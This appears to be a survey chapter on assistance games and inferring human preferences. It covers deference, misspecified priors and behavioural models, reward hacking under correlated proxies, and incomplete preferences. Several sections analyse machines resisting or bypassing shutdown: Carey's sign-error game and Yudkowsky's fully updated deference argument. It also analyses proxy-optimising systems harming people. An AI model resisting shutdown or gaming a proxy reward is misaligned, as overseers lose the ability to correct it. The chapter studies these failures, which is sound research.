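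## When what people want is not among the preferences considered

In the off-switch game, a machine gains by deferring instead of acting at once only if its prior gives some probability to negative values of U. If the prior runs from 5 to 95, the machine expects deferring to prevent no harm, so any penalty for deferring makes it act at once, even if the true U is −30.

Deference therefore protects people only against harms that the prior allows for (the support condition). The expected harm also has to exceed the loss from asking, so a prior that includes only slight harms may not be enough.

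Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a special case. If asking carries a penalty and the machine is certain of the person's utilities, it never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. In their model, a machine that is certain is also right, so the person loses nothing. But they point out that their conclusions about deference would hold even if the machine were certain but wrong, and then the person could lose a great deal.

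### Missing and surplus features

Designers usually specify the prior over U indirectly, by choosing a list of features, such as speed, price and comfort, and letting the machine learn how much the person cares about each. A preference for anything that isn't on the list then has prior probability zero.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied how this affects a robot's obedience. In each of many rounds in their model, a human orders an action and the robot decides whether to obey or do something else. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features, θ · φ(a), and only the human knows the weights θ. The human follows a Boltzmann model, so her orders are usually good but sometimes mistaken. The robot treats all her past orders as evidence about θ.

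Milli and colleagues define the autonomy advantage as the extra reward a robot can expect to earn over one that obeys blindly, and prove that it is never negative for the optimal robot. The optimal robot works out the average θ under its posterior and picks the best action for that average. Since the ordered action is always one of its options, it can't expect to do worse than it would by obeying. Milli and colleagues also show that the optimal robot obeys blindly exactly when the human is rational. If she makes mistakes, a robot that has learned her preferences can correct some of them.

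The expected gain in that proof is an average over the robot's own prior and its own model of the human. If the true θ is not drawn from that prior, the robot still expects to gain by disobeying but may in fact lose.

Milli and colleagues measured this by simulation, with 10 actions and 10 features. They drew the weights and the features of every action from a standard normal distribution. They set the human's noise parameter to 2, which corresponds to β = 0.5 in the Boltzmann formula given earlier. The robot used the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ (the weights that make the observed orders most probable) instead of the full posterior. With the right features, it gained more reward than a blindly obedient robot and approached the largest possible advantage. Its obedience fell over time until it followed only the optimal orders.

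They then gave the robot the wrong number of features. When the robot was missing features that mattered to the human, it obeyed less often than it should have, and the autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a robot that did as she said. When the robot had extra features that didn't matter to her, it obeyed more often than with the correct list. Its advantage stayed positive and still approached the maximum, because it could learn that the extra features had zero weight.

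Suppose ten features matter equally to a human, and a robot sees nine of them and has learned their weights perfectly. It picks the action that scores best on those nine. The tenth feature is unrelated to the others, so the chosen action scores zero on it on average. The robot achieves √(9/10), or about 95%, of the best action's value. If it sees only five of the ten features, it achieves about 71%. If the human's own orders would achieve more than the robot's choices, she would do better with a robot that always obeys, however long it has studied her.

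The robot disobeys more because it treats an order given for the sake of a feature missing from its model as a mistake. In an extreme example from Milli and colleagues, the robot has three possible actions, with features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action the single best one, so a robot that acts on its estimate of the weights will never carry out an order to take it. A person may have an excellent reason for wanting the middle action, but if that reason concerns a third feature that the model lacks, repeating the order won't help.

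Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few, and they propose a test for missing ones. The advice is sound within limits, but the simulated robots with extra features also had every feature that mattered. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a long list of features still lacks one that matters, which is the more likely situation for a designer who doesn't know what people care about.

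### A sign error in the reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a programming mistake has the same effect. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Only the human knows θ, and she tells the machine which action to take.

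With probability 0.9 the machine has the correct reward function. With probability 0.1 a sign error makes it maximise 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty machine values the risky action at 2 or 54, both of which are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says. The best outcomes that any human policy can achieve are:

| θ | Machine's reward function | Probability | Best possible reward |
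|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | 45% | 2 |
| 0 | Sign error | 5% | 2 |
| 1 | Correct | 45% | 1 |
| 1 | Sign error | 5% | −50 |

The last row alone contributes −2.5 to the average, and no reward in the game exceeds 2, so the game has a negative value under every human policy. The maximum is −1.05, compared with 1.5 if there were no errors. The maximum would be positive if the chance of a sign error were below about 5.9%, so the result depends on the size of the loss relative to the usual benefit.

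A shutdown button doesn't help. Carey added one that the human can press after the machine has chosen the risky action but before the reward arrives. Shutting down is worth 0, but the faulty machine values continuing at 2 or 54, so it continues despite the instruction, and the value of the game stays negative.

The theorems of Milli and colleagues and of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't apply here because, as Carey explains, they assume the machine has the correct posterior over θ. The faulty machine cannot reach that posterior because, according to its reward function, a rational human would order the risky action whether θ is 0 or 1. It therefore treats an order for the safe action as a random slip, equally likely under both values, and its posterior stays at 50:50. The support condition fails again because the machine considers only 2 and 54 as possible values for the risky action,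 whose true value is −50.

Suppose instead that the machine gave a 10% probability to having the sign wrong, and assumed that the human picks an action at random 1% of the time. A single order for the safe action would raise the probability that the risky one is worth −50 from 5% to about 91%, and the machine would obey. So a broader prior solves this problem, but Carey objects that a sign error is only one of many possible mistakes. A machine that deferred whenever it should would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable.

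Carey also considered a machine hard-coded to obey the shutdown instruction. The human can then order the safe action and press the button if the machine ignores her, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the machine can bypass the state in which the button works, a faulty one will do so and the value is negative again. Rewarding the machine for shutting down creates other problems. A large reward makes even a correct machine shut down, so the human gains nothing. A reward equal to what the machine would otherwise have expected works if bypassing the button slightly lowers the machine's reward, but fails if it slightly raises it. Carey therefore favours a small, verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is faulty.

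### Fully updated deference

In the article *updated deference*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes an argument that does not depend on a coding error. It concerns what happens once a machine has learned all it can from people.

Suppose a machine considers three utility functions equally likely, and each has a very different best outcome. Bringing about the best outcome for the right function is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0, so guessing has an expected value of 1/3. Suppose the machine also believes that the humans know which function is right and would achieve an outcome worth 0.6 on their own. If they reach for the off switch, letting them press it is worth 0.6, so the machine prefers that to guessing.

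But the machine could also stay on, study the humans until it knows which function is right, and then optimise that function itself. This is worth close to 1. Once it has finished learning, the machine has no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid being switched off now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the related point that a machine with another way to learn about U might disable the switch.

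The humans get what they want if the true function is one of the three candidates. Otherwise, the machine becomes certain of a wrong one, and nothing people do can change that. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a deliberately absurd example of a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The machine has something to learn from people until they tell it that the colour is red, after which it has no further use for them.

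The article argues that one obvious remedy, making the machine believe it can never find out which utility function is right, defeats the purpose. The machine defers to humans because it believes that what they do is closely connected to the right function, and if so, it can learn the function by watching them. Without that connection, it has no reason to defer. A machine with uncertainty that no observation can resolve will optimise the average of the remaining candidate functions, as if it had a fixed utility function.

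Russell, whose reply appears in the same Astral Codex Ten post, objected that the machine begins with a weak prior, which rules out very little, and converges only gradually. In his view, it would let itself be switched off, for the reasons given in the original paper. He also thought the argument undersold the progress in having machines search for human values. By analogy, writing down a method for finding square roots and proving it correct is real progress, and is much easier than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number.

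Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he said that nobody knows such a rule, and that a machine with a slightly wrong rule would extract the information it needed from people and then pursue the wrong goal. A perfect rule would produce a machine that does what people want, though even that machine would not let them shut it down.

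The reply from a broad prior succeeds if the prior includes what people actually want and their behaviour is enough to identify it. A fully updated machine would then resist a person only when she was about to make a mistake by her own standards. She may resent this, but it would be a gain by the measure used in a benefit theorem. Yudkowsky's argument shows that deference cannot make up for the lack of such a prior, because the machine stops deferring once it has learned all it can, whether or not it has learned what people want. The argument doesn't show that such a prior is impossible.

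So the dispute is mainly about how wide a prior can be. Milli and colleagues' results for surplus features favour a wide prior, but they knew which features it had to include. Demski and Garrabrant's point that an agent is smaller than the world it models suggests that no real prior will include everything. The argument has less force for a machine that will only ever have modest power or a short time to learn, because it may never learn everything the humans can teach it.

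### Neglected attributes and correlated proxies

Even if some error in the machine's final goal is unavoidable, a small error might do only a little harm when the neglected feature is unrelated to the others. In the ten-feature calculation above, a robot that ignored one such feature left it to chance and still earned about 95% of the best possible reward. But in the real world, money, time and space are limited, so getting more of one thing often means giving up another.

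Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person's utility increases with each of several attributes, and limited resources force a trade-off between them. The machine's objective includes only some of the attributes. They gave necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such incomplete objective for long enough makes the person's utility arbitrarily low.

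For example, suppose a person's utility is ln x + ln y, x + y can be at most 10, and x and y both start at 2. A machine that maximizes only x first uses the spare resources, which raises x to 8 and utility from 1.39 to 2.77. After that, it can increase x only by reducing y. At x = 9.9 and y = 0.1, utility is about −0.01, and it falls without limit as y approaches zero, even though the machine's objective keeps rising towards 10.

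The conditions matter because some utility functions limit the damage. If utility were √x + √y, the machine would end at x = 10 and y = 0 with a utility of 3.16, well below the best possible 4.47 but above the starting value of 2.83. The person can manage without y here, whereas in the first case the harm is unlimited because losing the last of y is unboundedly bad.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed two remedies. In the first, the machine keeps the attributes outside its objective unchanged, which would stop it at 2.77 in the logarithmic example. This requires it to track attributes that its objective doesn't include. In the second, the person revises the objective as the machine works. She could stop it at x = 8, ask for more y, and continue until both amounts were near 5. This works only if she notices the problem before it becomes serious and the machine accepts her corrections. The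 argument about fully updated deference casts doubt on the second condition.

A different approach assumes only that the machine's objective is somewhat related to the true one. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) suggested measuring this by the correlation r between the proxy (the reward the machine is given) and the true reward, over the situations and actions that arise under a known reference policy. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy yields less true reward than following the reference policy.

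Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a machine to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. If both rewards are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and the proxy's average there is zero, their theorem says that

true improvement ≥ r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

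G is the new policy's average proxy reward. The term χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's, and it grows quickly if the new policy spends time in situations the reference policy rarely reaches.

If G is 1, r is 0.7 and χ² is 1.5, the true reward improves by at least about 0.2. If the same proxy reward requires a larger departure, with a χ² of 4, the bound is −0.54 and the theorem no longer rules out harm. If χ² stays at 1.5 but the correlation r is only 0.4, the bound is −0.25. The right-hand side is exactly zero for the reference policy, so a policy that actually maximises it is guaranteed to do no worse than the reference policy, which makes the result a benefit theorem relative to that baseline.

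Its model class is much broader than a list of features, since every reward function that varies at all under the reference policy has some correlation with the proxy. But the designer has to know the correlation r, and the true reward is hidden. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 in a traffic simulation to 0.9 in a blood-glucose simulation. If the real correlation is lower than the assumed one, the bound can be false. The theorem also requires the new policy to avoid any situation that the reference policy never reaches, because the correlation doesn't constrain rewards there and they could be arbitrarily bad.

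In experiments on five environments, the method had better worst-case returns than the earlier method of Laidlaw and colleagues, which penalises departures from the reference policy. One environment was a pandemic simulation in which the proxy left out political costs, though the true reward weighted them as heavily as infections. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This version did best when the worst-case reward used only those features, but its performance declined when the evaluation included features absent from training. The general version was hardly affected by them.

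### People whom no utility function describes

So far the true preference has been some utility function that the machine failed to consider, but perhaps no utility function describes the person. Suppose someone cannot choose between a job as a teacher and a job as an engineer. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year for the teaching job would make her prefer it. Often she still cannot choose. A utility function cannot represent this, because it assigns one number to each job, and if the two numbers are equal, a small addition to one makes it larger. Her preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good.

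*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that this is normally true of human values. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, a utility function has to give them arbitrary weights, switch between inconsistent orderings, or leave some of them out. More data could not reveal the correct weights, because there would be none. Assistance games assume that the human has a utility function, which Spizzirri regards as a moral commitment disguised as a modelling choice.

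A broad prior, at least in its usual form, would not solve this problem, because even a prior over every possible utility function excludes a person who has none. The machine would converge on whichever utility function best predicts her choices, and could become certain of a trade-off she never made.

The usual way of collecting preferences hides the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers of language models typically show people two answers and ask which is better, so a person who finds the answers incomparable still has to pick one. The developers then assume that a single hidden reward explains the choices, and that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards.

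Benavoli and colleagues worked out what choices a machine would observe from such a person. Suppose she has two utilities, such as kindness and accuracy. When forced to choose between incomparable options, she weighs the utilities against each other, and the weights vary a little between occasions. Suppose option x is better than option y by 3 on the first utility and worse by 2 on the second. If the weight on the first utility averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she chooses x whenever that weight exceeds 0.4, which is about 84% of the time. If x were better on both utilities, she would choose it every time.

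A machine that assumes a single utility would infer that she prefers x and makes a mistake 16% of the time. A machine has less reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes, and in Benavoli and colleagues' model, a machine with no uncertainty never defers to such a person. The theorem then no longer protects her, even though her choices were reasonable and only the question was at fault.

Their remedy is to let people say that two options are incomparable, and to have the machine learn several utilities instead of one. One option then dominates another if it is better on every utility. In their new version of the off-switch theorem, a rational person allows the machine's proposal if it dominates the status quo and otherwise keeps the status quo. Deferring to the person is then never dominated by acting at once or doing nothing, whether or not the machine is uncertain.

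This is weaker than the original theorem, under which deferring was at least as good as either alternative. Suppose the machine knows that its proposal is worth 3 on one utility and −2 on the other, and that the status quo is worth zero on both. The person would keep the status quo, so deferring also yields zero on both. Neither acting nor deferring dominates the other, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer deferring. Benavoli and colleagues say that the machine takes no action when its options are incomparable, but this is an extra rule that doesn't follow from maximising utility.

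Benavoli and colleagues' result that acting at once never dominates deferring holds for any particular pair of utilities, but it can fail when the machine is uncertain about the utilities and compares averages, as in the original theorem. Suppose the proposal is equally likely to be worth (3, −1) or (−1, 3). The person would decline it in both cases, so deferring is worth (0, 0). Acting at once is worth (1, 1) on average, which is better on both utilities. The same can happen with the normally distributed beliefs that Benavoli and colleagues use. If the two values are independent, each with a mean and a standard deviation of 1, acting at once is worth 1 on each utility and deferring only about 0.91.

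The reason is that a person with incomplete preferences turns down trade-offs that look favourable on average. Whether a machine should respect this is as much a moral question as a mathematical one. Spizzirri makes a similar complaint about all methods that keep several objectives. These methods can represent a conflict between values, but to act, the machine still needs a weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision. He doubts that asking a human each time would be practical at scale. But it may be acceptable for a machine that makes a few important decisions.

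Benavoli and colleagues have a separate proposal for shutdown that doesn't depend on learning what people want. The machine ranks its options first by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and considers its task only to break ties. This strict ranking works however much the machine could gain from its task, whereas a bonus for compliance would have to exceed that gain and grow with the number of tasks. The ranking also avoids the support condition, since the machine complies whatever it believes about U. But the machine now defers because its designers imposed this priority directly, rather than because it is uncertain about preferences. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build this priority into a real system.

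Preferences can also change, sometimes because of the machine. Spizzirri gives the example of an assistant trained to obtain a user's consent before it takes important actions. Over time the user comes to trust it, partly because trusting users are easier to help, and approves things they would once have refused. The assistant still obtains explicit approval, but that approval may no longer mean what the designers intended. Spizzirri argues that new data would not fix this, because the meaning of consent has changed along with the user's answers. He accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited, closely monitored tools, and that his argument applies mainly to autonomous systems that change the world they operate in.

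A benefit theorem compares outcomes by one set of preferences, θ. If the assistant changes θ, the theorem must specify which version to use. Suppose a person values an evening of reading at 5 and an evening of watching videos at 2, and after a year with an assistant values them at 1 and 6. Replacing the reading with videos is a loss of 3 by the old preferences and a gain of 5 by the new ones, so even learning both sets of preferences perfectly would not settle whether the assistant had helped.

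## When people do not choose as the model says

Even if a machine's prior includes a person's true preferences, the machine still has to infer them from her choices. To do that it needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. If the rule is wrong, the machine can infer the wrong preferences from every choice it sees.

### Errors the machine expects and errors it does not

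Neth's example of Rob, the assistant who can book a hotel for Alice or ask her first, is a good place to start. Suppose that Alice's answer is sometimes wrong, because she is lying, deceiving herself or speaking over a bad line. With the prior from −10 to 90, the booking is good with probability 0.9 and then worth 45 on average, and otherwise worth −5. If her answer is wrong with probability e in either case, asking and abiding by the answer is worth

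0.9 · (1 − e) · 45 + 0.1 · e · (−5) = 40.5 − 41e

Booking outright is worth 40, so Rob should book without asking if Alice's error rate e is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. This threshold depends heavily on how sure Rob is. With the prior from −40 to 60, asking is worth 18 − 26e and booking is worth 10, so Rob should ask as long as Alice is wrong less than about 31% of the time. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident machine will stop deferring.

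Rob's model is correct in this example. He knows how often Alice is wrong, and booking is right given his prior. Neth objects that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying preferences correctly, but the outcome now depends on whether they have specified the prior correctly.

Misspecification is a different problem. Suppose Rob assumes that Alice is never wrong, when in fact she is wrong 5% of the time. He asks, expecting 40.5, and gets 38.45 on average. He would have done better to book. The four combinations are:

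| Error rate Rob assumes | True error rate | What Rob does | Average value | Best he could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | Asks | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 5% | 5% | Books | 40 | 40 |
| 0% | 5% | Asks | 38.45 | 40 |
| 5% | 0% | Books | 40 | 40.5 |

So a machine that trusts people too much defers too much, the opposite of the failure Neth describes. It loses 1.55 here, but only if its prior is right. If the booking is actually worth −30, which Rob's prior excludes, Alice loses 1.5 on average when Rob asks and 30 when he books without asking. In that case, Rob's misplaced trust in her answers protects her from the error in his prior.

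Neth doubts that it would work to build machines with the false belief that people never send misleading signals. Machines need an accurate model of human psychology for many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, and other errors in the model can stop a machine from deferring.

### Whether the machine wants to listen

Good's theorem on free evidence gives Rob a reason to hear Alice's answer, but not to abide by it. If Alice is wrong 2% of the time, asking and abiding by her answer is worth 39.68. If Rob could hear her answer and then decide for himself, he would get 40, because he would book regardless of what she said. Even after a "no", he would value the booking at about 2.8.

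Even the reason to listen depends on the theorem's premises. One premise is that the information is free, meaning that getting it changes neither the available options nor their value. Rob's question might violate this premise by changing what Alice wants. Neth sets this possibility aside but notes that a machine could have an incentive to give people preferences that are easier to satisfy.

Another premise is that the machine maximises expected utility. Some designers would prefer a machine that uses a range of probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify a single number. Suppose such a machine judges each option by its worst expected value over the range. It can bet on a fair coin, winning 3 on heads and losing 1 on tails, which is worth 1 on average. Before betting, it can find out for free whether the statement "the coin landed heads" has the same truth value as some unrelated claim.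 If its probability for the claim ranges from 0 to 1, either answer makes its probability for heads range from 0 to 1 too. It would then turn down the bet and get 0 instead of an expected 1, so by its own standards it does better to refuse the information.

The theorem also requires the machine to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth adds that even approximating the rule is NP-hard, and that a sophisticated machine would know it is a physical object that can malfunction. Suppose Alice is always right, but Rob thinks there is a probability q that he will process her answer backwards. By the same calculation as before, hearing her answer is then worth 40.5 − 41q, so if q is above 1.2% he would rather not hear it.

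These examples show that deference can fail, but not how often it would. An assistant as unsure as Rob is with the prior from −40 to 60 would still defer despite considerable error, whether Alice's or its own. Neth replies that a single failure could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, and that misleading signals are common enough to make failure a real possibility.

### Beliefs, biases and long-term plans

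A machine that does IRL usually watches many choices instead of asking one question, so it has more ways to go wrong. Steinhardt and Evans described several of these ways in a 2017 essay on misspecified IRL.

People act on what they believe, and the machine cannot observe their beliefs. If someone walks to a café that has closed, and the machine assumes she knew it was closed, it will conclude that she wanted a walk, when she wanted a drink. The machine misreads what people want in the same way, on a larger scale, when they see only part of the situation they are judging.

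People also have systematic biases. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's simulations, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. A rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, since waiting only makes the reward slightly smaller. One learner assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. After she had put the task off for six days, it assigned a very high probability to the hypothesis that finishing was worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the work, it attributed the whole sequence to noise and returned to roughly its original estimate. A second learner also considered hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs and rewards too much weight. It never assigned a high probability to the hypothesis that she didn't care about finishing.

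Irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour if the machine has the right model of it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so the machine learns nothing about the rewards from her route. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

Long-term plans are a problem because most data cover short periods. A website may record a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam she passes or the internship she gets as a result. Even complete data may not help much. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something on day 100. A model in which she simply enjoys boring work predicts 99% of her actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could get all of them right, but if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads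 to the goal, it may predict worse than the false model. This is less likely if the models are scored by log loss instead of by the number of correct predictions. If the false model gives boring work a probability of 99% every day, the model with the goal scores better as long as it gives her actual choices a probability of about 94.6% or more, which is still a high standard for a model of a person over 100 days.

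Steinhardt and Evans give a harder case in Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well, including what he would do in situations that never arise. Most people would still say that he is addicted and that an assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes. In the earlier cases, the false model would eventually make a bad prediction, such as that the worker would ignore a short cut to her goal, but the false model of Bob may never make one.

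### Options the person never considered

A choice is evidence about preferences only in comparison with the alternatives. In the Boltzmann model, for example, the probability of a choice depends on every option the person had, because the probabilities must sum to one. A robot can observe the choice but has to infer the options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts because she didn't notice a cheaper, larger one. Her choice is therefore not evidence of which pack she prefers. But suppose the robot's model treats both packs as options she considered, sets β to 1, and allows only two possibilities, that the flashy pack is worth 1 more to her than the other or 1 less. Each purchase then multiplies the odds that she prefers the flashy pack by about 2.7. After ten purchases,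 the odds are about 22,000 to 1.

Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in four simulated 20 × 20 grids, each with lava on some squares and a goal in one corner. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to her, and the robot inferred from it how much she minded lava and delay. For each kind of error, they drew six random pairs of real and assumed route sets in each grid, for a total of 24 cases. Regret was how much less reward the robot earned than a robot that knew the real set.

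| Could the person take the best route? | Routes the robot thought she had | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the real ones and some others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the real ones and some others | −0.001 |
| No | All the real ones and some others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the real ones and some others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, since the mistake was usually too small to change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large regrets, the worst of them 24.7. In these cases, a person whose routes were all bad chose the least bad one, but the robot thought her other options were all better, so it concluded that she wanted long routes through lava when she actually wanted short routes that avoided it.

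A short theorem explains why the small numbers in the first two rows cancel. If the person would make the same choice from either set, and every mix-up is as likely as its reverse, the average regret is exactly zero, because swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain. The losses and gains don't cancel for someone whose robot makes the same mistake every time.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming that people consider too many options rather than too few. In the simulations this avoided the disasters, but it still did some harm when the person had missed the best option, as the shopper did. The sets of options were also random. In one test with a more realistic bias, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the regret was 0.67. Some behavioural models also tolerate more error than others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning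 from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the Boltzmann model is robust to quite a range of misspecifications, while the assumption of optimal choice is robust to none.

### People who teach and people who do not

Under the best pair of policies in an assistance game, the human often teaches the robot, so a designer has to decide whether the robot should expect to be taught. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call people literal if they act as they would alone and pedagogic if they choose actions that inform the robot. A robot can interpret people on either assumption.

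The block-building example illustrates the choice. Suppose the shape that needs both new blocks at the side has a prior probability of 20%, and the shape that needs one at the side and one on top has 80%. A literal person who wants the second shape starts with either block equally often, while a pedagogic one always starts on top. The pair then completes the right shape this often:

| | Robot expects teaching | Robot does not expect teaching |
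|---|---|---|
| Person teaches | 100% | 80% |
| Person does not teach | 60% | 80% |

Milli and Dragan prove that the order is the same in every game where the two players share a payoff. A matched pedagogic pair does at least as well as a pedagogic person with a literal robot, who do at least as well as a literal pair, who do at least as well as a literal person with a pedagogic robot. The proof takes three steps:

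- The pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal robot cannot help her.
- A pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does.
- The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot cannot help her either.

A designer who doesn't know which sort of person the robot will meet therefore risks less by not expecting to be taught.

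They then tested robots on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people, who each moved through grids towards a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Each robot had to identify the right one from a person's route. Some participants earned points only for their own route. The others also earned whatever a second person would score after learning from it, so they had a reason to teach.

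As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. In theory, the pedagogic robot should have done better with people who were trying to teach, but the literal robot did slightly better with them too, though the difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan found that the pedagogic model better described only 70% of the people who were supposed to be teaching, whereas the literal model better described 89.7% of the others. When they simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%. It would still have done better than the literal robot, so real people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

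Replacing the model with one that predicts people better may not fix the problem. Milli and Dragan tried a blend of the two models, which fitted the teaching data far better than either alone, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They also prove that a better predictor can infer preferences worse. In their example, a robot has seen three demonstrations from people with objective A and six from people with objective B. One of the three and two of the six were the same ambiguous signal. One model matches these frequencies exactly, and another doubles the frequency of the ambiguous signal under B. The first gives the demonstrations four times the probability that the second does, but the second gives the nine true objectives a higher joint probability, 0.148 compared with 0.125.

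This happens because the robot's prior is also wrong. It treats A and B as equally likely, but B is twice as common in the data. With the accurate model, the ambiguous signal leaves the robot undecided, while the inaccurate model happens to push it towards B by the right amount. With the correct prior, the accurate model would also score 0.148, so the example is no reason to prefer inaccurate models of people. It does show that correcting one part of a model can make the inferences worse if another part is still wrong.

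### Feedback that is biased in some situations

Feedback may also mislead only in certain situations. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, derives a limit on how well any learner can do in that case. The conditions are narrow:

- Situations arise independently from a fixed distribution, and a share α of them are hard.
- The world is one of two kinds, whose rewards differ only in the hard situations. Following the best policy for the wrong world costs γ on average.
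- In hard situations, a comparison favours the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other.
- In all other situations, the comparison is a coin flip.
- The learner sees n situations and may request one comparison in each.

In at least one of the two worlds, the learner's expected loss is then at least

(γ/4) · exp(−n · α · κ), where κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε)

If 1% of situations are hard and ε is 0.1, the loss after 1,000 situations is at least 11% of γ. After 10,000 situations the bound is below 0.01% of γ, so it does not rule out a small loss in the long run, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*. Gaikwad also shows that a device that flags hard situations would help. With the same numbers, about 230 comparisons in flagged situations reduce the expected loss to 1% of γ, although it takes about 23,000 situations to find 230 hard ones.

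Both results assume that people's comparisons differ between the two worlds, but the stated conditions don't always guarantee this. Suppose there are only two actions, X and Y, and which one is better in hard situations depends on the world, as in the simulation that Gaikwad specifies but does not report running. In the world where X is better, people favour X 60% of the time. In the world where Y is better, they favour Y only 40% of the time, so they still favour X 60% of the time. The data are the same in both worlds, so we can't distinguish the worlds by collecting more comparisons or using the flag.

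If comparisons differ between the worlds and the learner knows how, the truth is in its model class and it only needs more data. But if a misspecified learner assumes that people always tend to favour the better action, and it is in the world where they tend to favour the worse one, each comparison makes it more confident of the wrong action, and its loss approaches γ and stays there.

### Why simplicity does not separate preferences from biases

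The identical worlds are a small example of a general problem. Someone who wants X and judges well can behave exactly like someone who wants Y and judges badly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied what a machine could infer about a person's preferences if it already knew what that person would do in every possible situation.

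Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all of her rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) is the policy she actually follows. They prove that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because the planner could ignore its input and always produce her actual policy. An earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues then implies that, whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible under some reward function it cannot rule out.

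Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Three absurd explanations turn out to be nearly as simple as any explanation can be:

- She wants nothing, and just happens to act this way.
- Her only desire at each moment is to do what she in fact does, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
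- Her only desire is to avoid doing what she in fact does, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program can compute her policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each absurd explanation is the policy plus a few lines of code, which makes it nearly as simple as any pair can be. Every explanation also has a mirror image, in which she wants the opposite and plans against her own wants, and its program is longer by only two minus signs. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't remove the problem.

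"Nearly as simple" means within a constant number of bits, which depends on the programming language. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of ten bits changes the probability by a factor of about 1,000. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a simplicity prior would give a person's preferences and their opposites similar probabilities, but it does mean that no observation of her behaviour can change the ratio between those probabilities.

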